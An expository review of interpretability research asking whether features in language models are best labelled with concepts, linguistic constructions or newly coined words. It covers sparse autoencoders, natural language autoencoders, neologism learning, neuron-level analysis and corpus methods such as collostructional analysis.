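A feature that represents a bridge is easy to label with a concept. People don't ordinarily call the past tense a concept, but linguistics already has a category for it. *LinguaLens* tests whether a model has features that match such categories. It takes 145 properties from textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, and sorts them into morphology (the structure of words), syntax (the structure of sentences), semantics (meaning) and pragmatics (what speakers do with language in context).

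Each property comes with 50 pairs of sentences. One sentence has the property, and the other is a copy with the smallest edit that removes it while keeping the meaning as close as possible. "Her eyes shine like stars", for instance, contains a simile and "Her eyes shine" does not. The researchers ran the pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE on each of its 32 layers, and calculated two probabilities for each feature:

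$$PS = P(\text{active with the property} \mid \text{inactive without it})$$

$$PN = P(\text{inactive without the property} \mid \text{active with it})$$

*PS* measures whether the property is sufficient to switch the feature on, and *PN* whether it is necessary. A feature counts as active when it is at or above its median activation. Suppose a feature is active in 40 of the 50 sentences with a simile and in 5 of the edited copies, all of them copies of sentences among those 40. The feature is off in the other 45 copies, and adding the simile switches it on in 35 of them, so *PS* is 0.78. Removing the simile switches the feature off in 35 of the 40 sentences where it was active, so *PN* is 0.88. *LinguaLens* uses the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.82, as its overall score.

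That is also the average for English syntax. The averages for English morphology, semantics and pragmatics are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.79. For Chinese, they range from 0.64 for morphology to 0.86 for syntax. These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same score to pick the best features out of tens of thousands, before GPT-4o checked the top ten. Still, textbook categories clearly pick out features whose activity changes with the linguistic property.

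The interventions are less impressive. The researchers set a feature to 10 to strengthen a property, or to 0 to weaken it, and GPT-4o judged whether the property had become more or less prominent in the model's text. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layer. The success rates for five properties were:

| Property | Level | Strengthened (control) | Weakened (control) |
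|---|---|---|---|
| past tense | morphology | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) |
| linking verb | syntax | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) |
| causality | semantics | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) |
| simile | semantics | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) |
| politeness | pragmatics | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) |

Strengthening the features worked better than changing random ones for all five properties. Weakening them had a clear effect only for politeness. The gap for past tense was four points, which is two of 50 trials, and for simile the random features did better. *LinguaLens* suggests that several features control a property together, so the others compensate when one is missing. But in tests on simile and politeness, changing up to four features at once helped little.

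Constructions span the levels that organise these results. *LinguaLens* acknowledges that some properties fall between levels, but its sentence pairs can't always show what a feature responds to. "Would you please sit down" and "Please sit down" differ in politeness, in word order and in the words "would you". A feature active only on the first might represent politeness in general, the inverted word order, or the polite request construction *would you please* plus a verb. To separate these possibilities, one would need polite requests in other forms ("I'd be grateful if you sat down") and the same words without the request ("Would you please your parents by going?").

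Using 50 English sentences, *LinguaLens* finds that morphology and basic syntax dominate layers 0–2, complex syntax layers 3–8, pragmatics layers 9–16, and meaning and rhetoric the rest. This seems to support the division into linguistic levels, though the levels overlap, since coordination, metaphor, politeness and euphemism each appear among the main properties of two layer ranges.

Results from comparing languages are harder to explain with constructions. For 24 properties found in both English and Chinese, the two languages shared more features in semantics and pragmatics than in morphology and syntax. A concept describes these shared features better than a construction does, as it also does for a feature for plurals in many languages.

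### One label, many features

The usual complaint about existing labels is that they are too vague. Paulo and colleagues printed the labels of randomly chosen features that were active on one ordinary sentence. One label began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which describes most nouns in English. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would give about 0.5. Another label, for feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence, scored 0.95 and 0.88.

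The choice of examples explains some of the vagueness. When Paulo and colleagues gave the labelling model only the strongest examples, it produced short, specific labels that missed the weaker ones. When they sampled from the whole range, the labels could become too broad. Feldhus and Kopf raise the open question of whether language models favour simple labels, such as city names, and overlook relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement. Such a bias would hide constructions in particular. Auto-interpretation does sometimes produce something close to a construction label. The label for one feature in the same sentence, "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue", pairs a form with a function and scored 0.90 and 0.82.

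A label can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had given the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 layers, but their notes show that some of these were active in algebra or scientific text, some were active in several languages, and some predicted the words "are" or "were".

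McCann measures the loss in bits. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ the number that share label $a$, the information a label gives about which feature it belongs to is, on average,

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. A reader given the label "plural nouns" still has 101 candidates and needs another 6.7 bits to identify the right one. Averaged over all the features, the labels supply 6.65 bits and leave 2.85, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

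The usual scores can't detect this problem. If two features are active on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same detection score, however high it is. McCann proposes comparing each feature with its closest neighbours. Suppose one feature is active on plural subjects ("The dogs bark") and another on plural objects ("She fed the dogs"), and both have the label "plural nouns". A judge given only that label can't tell which sentence activates the first feature, so the label scores 0.5. "Plural subjects" would score close to 1.

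"Plural subjects" is an ordinary textbook category, though, and the experts had already used it for 18 other features. Colliding labels are therefore an argument for more specific labels, whether or not they come from constructions. Construction labels would collide too if a dictionary had several features for the same construction, or if features in different layers responded to the same text. McCann grants that some collisions may be harmless, because a model may represent the same thing at several layers. He studied only one set of labels, all written by people. He expects machine-written labels to collide more often but hasn't measured this.

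Researchers have also tried writing labels as semantic regexes, which are formal patterns rather than phrases. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a label directly from a feature's direction, without any activating text. On 1,000 features with especially reliable labels, their best model agreed with the existing label 56% of the time. But it had learned from labels that were based on activating text, so its own labels are likely to show the same tendencies.

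### Describing activations in free prose

Researchers can also do without labels for individual features and describe the whole activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, a truncated copy, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is close to the original $h$. The standard measure is the fraction of variance explained,

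$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic trained on its Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unlike an SAE, an NLA has no fixed dictionary, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether its terms should be words, concepts or constructions. Before the main training, the verbaliser learns from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes under instructions to cover syntactic constraints as well as topic, tone and genre. The verbaliser can therefore describe a sentence's form and function together. For "She didn't get to Berlin, let alone", a good explanation might mention that a more distant city should come next, without needing the term *let alone construction*.

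The explanations can also be connected to behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", the NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions to activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This steering made Claude end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of the attempts.

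But a false explanation can still allow an activation to be reconstructed well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards text that picks out the right activation, whether or not it describes that activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations contained a hidden code, and found that shuffling them or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. That doesn't answer the objection, because a false explanation could pass both tests. Their better evidence is that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference is too noisy to identify which claims are false.

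NLA explanations often contain false claims, and researchers have reported different effects of training on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed steady throughout training on Claude models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models added more and more unsupported detail, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. They limited the problem by training explanations to distinguish whole distributions of possible activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, and separately let NLAs draw on activations from several layers and positions, but found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.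 An NLA may also be describing the text more than the model's processing of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Anurin, who found that the openly released NLAs largely summarise their input.

Even if an NLA's descriptions were perfectly accurate, researchers would still have to choose a unit of analysis. An NLA writes about 500 tokens on each activation and may describe the same pattern differently every time. To find out how often a model uses a pattern, or whether two activations share one, researchers have to sort these descriptions into categories. They have to decide, for example, whether "a negated claim followed by a stronger contrast" and "the phrase *let alone*" belong in the same category.

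## The case for new words or a different unit

Sorting those descriptions assumes that people already have suitable categories for what a model represents. Some researchers doubt this and think many of a model's concepts need new words. Others doubt that an SAE feature is stable enough to name. Either objection would apply to constructions as much as to ordinary concepts.

### Concepts without a word

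Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They think some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect even the seemingly shared ones to differ on close inspection. Their best examples come from games. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised top Go players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. Other researchers later found new chess concepts in the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

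But AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, while language models learn largely from sentences that people wrote, so the gap between human and machine concepts may well be narrower for grammar than for chess. Hewitt and colleagues assume that the gap exists but don't measure it.

Hewitt and colleagues also worry about confirmation bias. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Anyone who reads the label "sentiment" will tend to assume that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write *sentiment* with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron responds to probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has studied yet.

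A new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would rarely be reused, while "thing" applies to almost everything. By this standard, the double-object pattern and *give someone a call* could both deserve names, since they recur and support different predictions.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything new by combining existing words, but they think such descriptions are too cumbersome to build on. Without the word "house", for example, English would have no "houseboat". Linguists already coin terms for the same reason. "The *let alone* construction" stands for a page of conditions on negation, contrast and scale, so researchers can use the name instead of repeating them. In this respect, names of constructions are closer to the proposed new words than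 to everyday vocabulary, although linguists coined them to describe human speakers, not models.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues also show how a person and a model could come to share a new word. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and its first layer receives these embeddings as input. The researchers add one token, $w$, with its own embedding $E_w$, and put it in prompts. Each of the $n$ prompts $p_i$ comes with a response they want, $a_i$, and one they don't, $b_i$. Training looks for the embedding that makes the average loss as small as possible:

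$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, a_i, b_i;\ E_w)$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the wanted response becomes more likely relative to the unwanted one. Training changes only $E_w$, so the model behaves as before whenever the new word is absent.

In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600–1000 words". Google's Gemma model never met the length limits on the test prompts with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

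In another experiment, the researchers taught Gemma a new word for diversity, using a series of different answers that a stronger model had given to the same prompts. They then had Gemma guess the correct number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a $1 - (8/9)^{10}$, or 69%, chance of finding it within ten guesses. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. Adding the new word to the prompt raised that chance substantially.

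Both experiments taught the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model instead, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the difference between the best and the worst. Responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, and those that were "extremely not" good averaged 3.2. The gap is small, although Gemma gave most responses a 4.

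In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models what their new words meant. They had trained one word on one-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, the list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because English speakers wouldn't use it to mean brief.

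They tested each explanation the same way, by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. For the longer explanations, Gemma answered a questionnaire and another model summarised the answers. The table gives the change in behaviour as a percentage of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples.

| What the new word stood for | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
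|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| one-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The explanations worked nearly as well as the words themselves, except in the one case that concerned a particular word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" a lot in its answers to the questionnaire without mentioning it. If models are generally worse at describing form than meaning, their answers about a construction would describe only part of it. But one case is weak evidence, and *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, raises the opposite possibility, that explanations fail more often for tasks that depend less on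 particular words.

So far, each of these new words labels a behaviour that researchers defined with examples, not a feature. It takes effect when a user types it, so it specifies an effect on the output but not the inputs that would activate a feature. Training a word on text that a model writes while a feature's activation is raised might capture what the feature does, but someone would still have to find out what activates it.

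### Do construction labels invite the same bias?

A linguist looking for *let alone* in a model is about as likely to fool herself as someone looking for sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) therefore recommends routine comparisons with randomised models.

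Construction labels are especially prone to the salmon problem because there are so many constructions to try. Suppose a researcher has ten pairs of sentences, and a feature passes if it picks out the sentence with the construction in every pair. An irrelevant feature that picks correctly half the time passes with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 16 features in a dictionary of 16,384 would pass by luck. With twenty pairs, the expected number falls to 0.016, but a researcher who tried 1,000 constructions would be back to about 16 in total. Real features are inactive on most text, so they should pass by luck less often than this. Features that respond to a word in the construction would pass far more often.

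A construction label is easier to refute than a vague label like "sentiment" because researchers can test it on near misses. For the construction in "he can't walk, much less run", one near miss is the ordinary comparison "it costs much less". A feature in an untrained model might well respond to the words "much less", but the model has not learned to tell the two uses apart. Researchers who choose a label by looking only at sentences that fit it lose this advantage. A new word avoids the bias of an existing label, but it predicts nothing until someone has studied the feature, and until then nobody can show that it is wrong.

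### Splitting and absorption

Even researchers who test carefully assume that the feature is worth naming. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the choice of SAE affects which features there are to name.

In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for mathematics, for example, may split into features for algebra and geometry. In an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They don't regard this as a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise. But because of splitting, whether *give someone a call* has its own feature may depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

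Absorption is harder to spot. Another feature in Gemma appeared to respond to words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A separate feature was active on "short", and its direction had absorbed some of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that separate feature, the model became much less likely to give S as the word's first letter. Removing the feature had little effect if they first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

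The sparsity penalty causes this because it favours a single entry for "short" and its first letter, just as it would favour a merged entry for contrast and *let alone*. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared as soon as one of them occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

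A constructicon contains many relations like the one between "short" and S. If *give someone a call* has its own entry in the SAE, the entry for the double-object pattern may be active on "She baked him something" and inactive on "She gave him a call". The SAE would cause this, so the gap would not show that the general label was wrong or that the category needed a new word. Gemma could still use the first letter of "short", so a new word for "starts with S, except for *short*" would describe how the SAE divided the activations rather than how the model groups words.

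### Different dictionaries for the same model

An SAE starts training from random numbers, which are set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They then paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

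Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity agreed more than those that keep only the *K* largest coefficients. Earlier studies of small SAEs with the penalty had found that over 90% of features recurred.

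Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have thought of the first label. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

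This is a problem for rare constructions such as *let alone*, because rarely active features were the least likely to recur in other SAEs.

SAE users can respond by training several SAEs and labeling only the features that keep coming back. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a large study across models and types of SAE, the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. A vocabulary that covered only those features would leave out many entries but relatively little of what the model uses, though it might miss the rare patterns that linguists find most interesting.

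A more basic doubt is whether a feature is a direction. In a 2024 forum post, Smith argued that the "strong feature hypothesis", that every feature of a model is a direction, could be wrong. He distinguished it from a weak version, on which only some features are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two directions that each steered the model towards their own task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third one.

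If features in general behaved like this, a direction would need several names, one for each range of strengths, and activation strength could not represent how typical an example is of its construction. But Hewitt trained these directions to produce the effect, so they show only that such directions exist. He replies that he sees no reason to consider an SAE's directions more natural than his, but he accepts that some directions may have a single, steady meaning.

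### Do features have meanings of their own?

Philosophers have a related disagreement about what gives words their meaning. Holism says that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, while the decompositional view is that its meaning is made up of simpler parts. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks which view fits a language model.

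Before SAEs, the holist picture seemed natural. A model places words with similar meanings close together, and on this picture a word's meaning depends on its neighbours rather than on what any single dimension stands for. SAE features suggest instead that the model builds the meaning of "king" out of parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. The features can look like parts of the meaning because an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding them together.

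Grindrod rejects this inference with an analogy. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, some strips would be identical and could be combined with others to rebuild many different words. A strip would still not be part of any word's meaning. People can often interpret features, unlike the strips, but being useful for reconstruction is not enough to give a feature a meaning.

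Grindrod also looks at actual features. In a model with a single layer, four features account for most of the activation at "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". One responds to forms of "grow", another to the ending *-ing*, and a third seems to respond to words that often precede "me" or "myself". The fourth appears to respond to verbs used with a body part, as in "her nostrils flared". Grindrod points out that the first accounts for most of this activation, which makes this a poor example of a meaning composed of simpler ones. The example suits a constructionist better, since *-ing* is a construction and a verb with a body part is at least a pattern with open positions. But Grindrod chose "growing" because its features were unusually tidy.

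His random sample of 25 labels from Gemma 2 2B is less encouraging. Most of them name topics, such as salt, roofs, air conditioning and sports injuries. Only one mentions a multi-word phrase, "working on" and related expressions. I see no sign in these labels of a dictionary full of constructions, though the sample is small and auto-interpretation may have missed some patterns.

Grindrod thinks the holist picture still holds. If he is right, the differences between SAEs are less surprising, because two systems can preserve the same relations between words while dividing up the space differently. A list of separate labels would then be the wrong format for any vocabulary of features, because each entry would also need to include how the feature relates to its neighbours. Construction grammar suits this better than a plain list of concepts does, since a constructicon already consists of constructions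 and the links between them.

### Back to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued for returning to neurons, which many had given up on because so many seemed polysemantic. A model's neurons don't depend on a second network or its random seed, so everyone studying the same model would be naming the same units.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, often with small related ones, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He notes that the numbers depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one thing.

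One of his examples fits none of the usual labels. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". "Diy" is linked to "iy" by form and to "do it yourself" by meaning, so no single form or meaning covers all three. A chain like this could count as a construction under Goldberg's idea of a construction as a cluster of remembered uses, but not under a definition that requires one form paired with one meaning.

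Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the details for another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts they studied increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the comparison was with random text, which rarely contains near misses, so the test has the same weakness as detection scores for SAE features.

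In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what neurons output. They read each neuron's contribution with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure how many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

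The inputs to this neuron have little in common, and the automatic description of them doesn't mention "John". The word "John" is an excellent label for its output, and neither a concept nor a construction would be better. So although neurons would be more stable units to describe, we would still have to decide whether to describe them with words, concepts or constructions.

SAE users can also point to drawbacks of neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These figures cover all layers, so they aren't directly comparable with an SAE's, but the SAE in which Chanin and colleagues studied "short" described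 one layer of Gemma 2 2B with about 59 active features per token, few enough for a person to read their labels. In another reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the company used and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

The two approaches may also suit different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the activations that pass from layer to layer, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. If she is right, researchers could label neurons individually but would still need SAEs or something like them to describe those activations.

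## What counts as a construction: evidence from corpora

"The *let alone* construction" only works as a label for a neuron or SAE feature if people can agree on what belongs to the construction. A whole vocabulary of such labels also requires agreement on which constructions exist. If linguists following the same procedure produced different lists, nobody could say whether a feature matched an entry. Linguists use corpora, which are large collections of real text and speech, to make their decisions repeatable.

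### The same words in different constructions

Searching for particular words is the easiest procedure to repeat. It works for *let alone*, less well for *much less*, and even less well for two related strings that Scivetti and colleagues also checked in the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA).

| String | Uses per billion tokens | True instances out of 100 | Estimated uses of the construction per billion tokens |
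|---|---|---|---|
| *let alone* | 8,631 | 100 | 8,311–8,631 |
| *much less* | 13,184 | 44 | 4,570–7,089 |
| *not to mention* | 8,803 | 38 | 2,561–4,207 |
| *never mind* | 2,974 | 31 | 677–1,209 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. *Let alone* is the most common of the four constructions, although *much less* is the most common string. A search for the words can't distinguish the construction from sentences like "I asked him not to mention it" and "Never mind, I'll do it". To tell them apart, someone who already knows what the construction means has to read the sentences.

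Patterns with more open positions have the same problem. "Problems arise from ignoring advice" and "She refrained from replying" both contain a verb, *from* and a verb ending in *-ing*. In the first sentence, ignoring advice causes the problems, while in the second, she deliberately doesn't reply. A handbook chapter, *Corpora and grammar* (2009), lists the verbs that occur with each meaning in the British National Corpus. *Come*, *result* and *arise* top the list for the first meaning, *refrain*, *keep* and *abstain* top the list for the second, and no verb appears in both. So the words that fill a slot can help distinguish two constructions that look the same.

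### Measuring what a slot attracts

*Collostructions* (Stefanowitsch and Gries, 2003) builds on this idea with a statistical method called collostructional analysis, which measures how strongly a construction attracts or repels each word that could fill one of its slots. The name blends "construction" with "collocation", the linguist's term for words that tend to occur together.

One of their cases is the verb *give* in the double-object pattern ("Mary gave John a book"). They used the British part of the International Corpus of English, in which annotators had marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. *Corpora and grammar* includes the full table, with the counts expected by chance in brackets.

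| | *give* | Other verbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-object pattern | 461 (9) | 574 (1,026) | 1,035 |
| Other constructions | 699 (1,151) | 136,930 (136,478) | 137,629 |
| Total | 1,160 | 137,504 | 138,664 |

The expected count assumes that verbs and constructions combine at random, so it depends only on the totals:

$$E = \frac{1{,}035 \times 1{,}160}{138{,}664} \approx 8.7$$

The observed count is more than 50 times as high. To score the difference, Stefanowitsch and Gries used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the totals stayed the same and only chance were at work. For *give*, the probability is so small that their software printed it as 0. Gries (2024), in *Collostructional Methods*, scores the same table with another statistic, which compares the observed count $O$ with the expected count $E$ in all four cells:

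$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E} \approx 3{,}206$$

A score of about 3.8 would already be significant at the usual 5% level.

The same calculation can be used to rank the other verbs. *Give* comes first, followed by *tell*, *send*, *offer* and *show*, nearly all of which involve transferring something, if only information. Only *make* and *do* occur in the pattern significantly less often than chance would predict. This fits Goldberg's view that the pattern has a meaning of its own, which comes from *give*.

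But a theory without constructions could also explain most of the table. *Give* and *tell* would still rank highest if the mental dictionary recorded that they take two objects. Stefanowitsch and Gries answer with sentences like "Pat hit Chris the ball", where, as with *bake*, the idea of transfer can't come from the verb. This is a good argument, but it depends on rare verbs that contribute almost nothing to the scores. *Corpora and grammar* accepts that linguists who deny that grammatical patterns have meanings could use the method too.

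A high score also can't establish that a pattern is a construction, because the researcher has to choose the pattern before counting anything. Stefanowitsch and Gries acknowledge that deciding what counts as an instance may take theoretical judgement. For "an accident waiting to happen", they read all 35 examples in the British National Corpus, because a search for nearby nouns also returned *horizon*, from a sentence about something "just over the horizon, waiting to happen".

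The method sometimes leads to a proposal for a new construction. In *Collostructional Analysis*, Gilquin and Gries (2025) describe a study by Hampe of sentences with an object followed by a second noun phrase, such as "They called him a fool". The verb slot attracted so many verbs of naming, including *call*, *name* and *term*, that Hampe proposed a separate construction for saying what something is. Although her evidence came from the corpus, she still had to decide that the verbs formed a group.

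The rankings are also less exact than they look. *Fold* and *process* seemed to be among the verbs most typical of English commands, as in "Fold the short edge to the centre", but each ranked high because of just one of the corpus's 500 files. A larger corpus also produces more extreme probabilities even when the proportions stay the same. Gilquin and Gries therefore recommend reporting frequency, strength of association and spread across texts separately, at least in theoretical work. They add that early estimates of the uncertainty suggest many published rankings are much less precise than they appeared.

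### Productivity, entrenchment and preemption

**Productivity** is how freely a slot accepts different fillers, including new ones. Linguists estimate it by counting the different fillers and how many of them occur only once, since a pattern that people extend to new words produces many one-off examples. The 35 examples of "waiting to happen" contain 11 different fillers. *Accident* accounts for 14 and *disaster* for 12, and the other nine, including *earthquake* and *dream*, occur once each.

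The construction in "He would think nothing of walking ten miles" allows more varied words in its slot. In the same corpus, Stefanowitsch and Gries list 27 verbs that it attracts, of which 22 occur once and five twice. A feature for this slot should therefore be active with almost any suitable verb. By contrast, a feature active only on *accident* and *disaster* would cover about three quarters of the "waiting to happen" examples without representing an open slot.

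**Entrenchment** is the degree to which repeated use has fixed a pattern in a speaker's memory as a unit. An entrenched pattern need not be common. *Hazard a guess* occurs only 187 times in COCA, or about once in five million words, yet half of the people Goldberg tested supplied *a guess* after *hazard*. They seem to have learned how often the two go together. Gries cites sentence-completion and self-paced reading experiments in which association scores sometimes predicted people's behaviour better than raw frequency did. Even so, Schmid and Kuechenhoff conclude that the relation between corpus frequency and entrenchment is still poorly understood.

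**Statistical preemption** is a proposed explanation of how speakers learn what not to say. "Tell me this" is fine, but "Explain me this" sounds wrong to most English speakers, though the two verbs have similar meanings. On this account, people keep hearing "Explain this to me" where the double-object pattern would have worked just as well, and they conclude that *explain* doesn't allow that pattern.

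Corpora contain the kind of imbalance that preemption requires. In the British corpus, *tell* occurs 128 times in the double-object pattern and twice in the competing pattern with *to*. If *tell* followed the overall ratio for verbs in these patterns, about 84 of its 130 uses would have *to*. *Bring* has the opposite imbalance, with 7 double-object uses and 82 with *to*.

Yet "He told the story to his children" is good English, so even a very lopsided count can reflect a preference rather than a grammatical rule. The counts also don't show that speakers learn from the imbalance. A missing form is even harder to interpret. If chance predicts only 0.1 uses of a verb in some pattern, a linguist can conclude nothing from finding none, but if it predicts 50, the absence needs an explanation. Someone labeling a feature could use the same reasoning before concluding that the feature doesn't respond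 to a certain filler.

### Algorithms that find constructions

All these measurements start from a pattern that a linguist has chosen. In *Exploring the Constructicon*, Dunn (2023) instead used an algorithm to find the patterns in six million words of English, drawn equally from Twitter, Wikipedia and other web pages.

The algorithm describes every word as the word itself, as a part of speech, and as a member of a cluster of words that occur in similar contexts. "How to track a phone" can then be an example of *how to* + verb + determiner + noun, or of a more specific or more general pattern. With three descriptions for each of its five words, this phrase alone has 3⁵ = 243 candidate constructions.

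To choose among them, the algorithm measures how well one element predicts another. The measure, ΔP, is the probability of X when Y is present minus the probability of X when Y is absent:

$$\Delta P = P(X \mid Y) - P(X \mid \text{not } Y)$$

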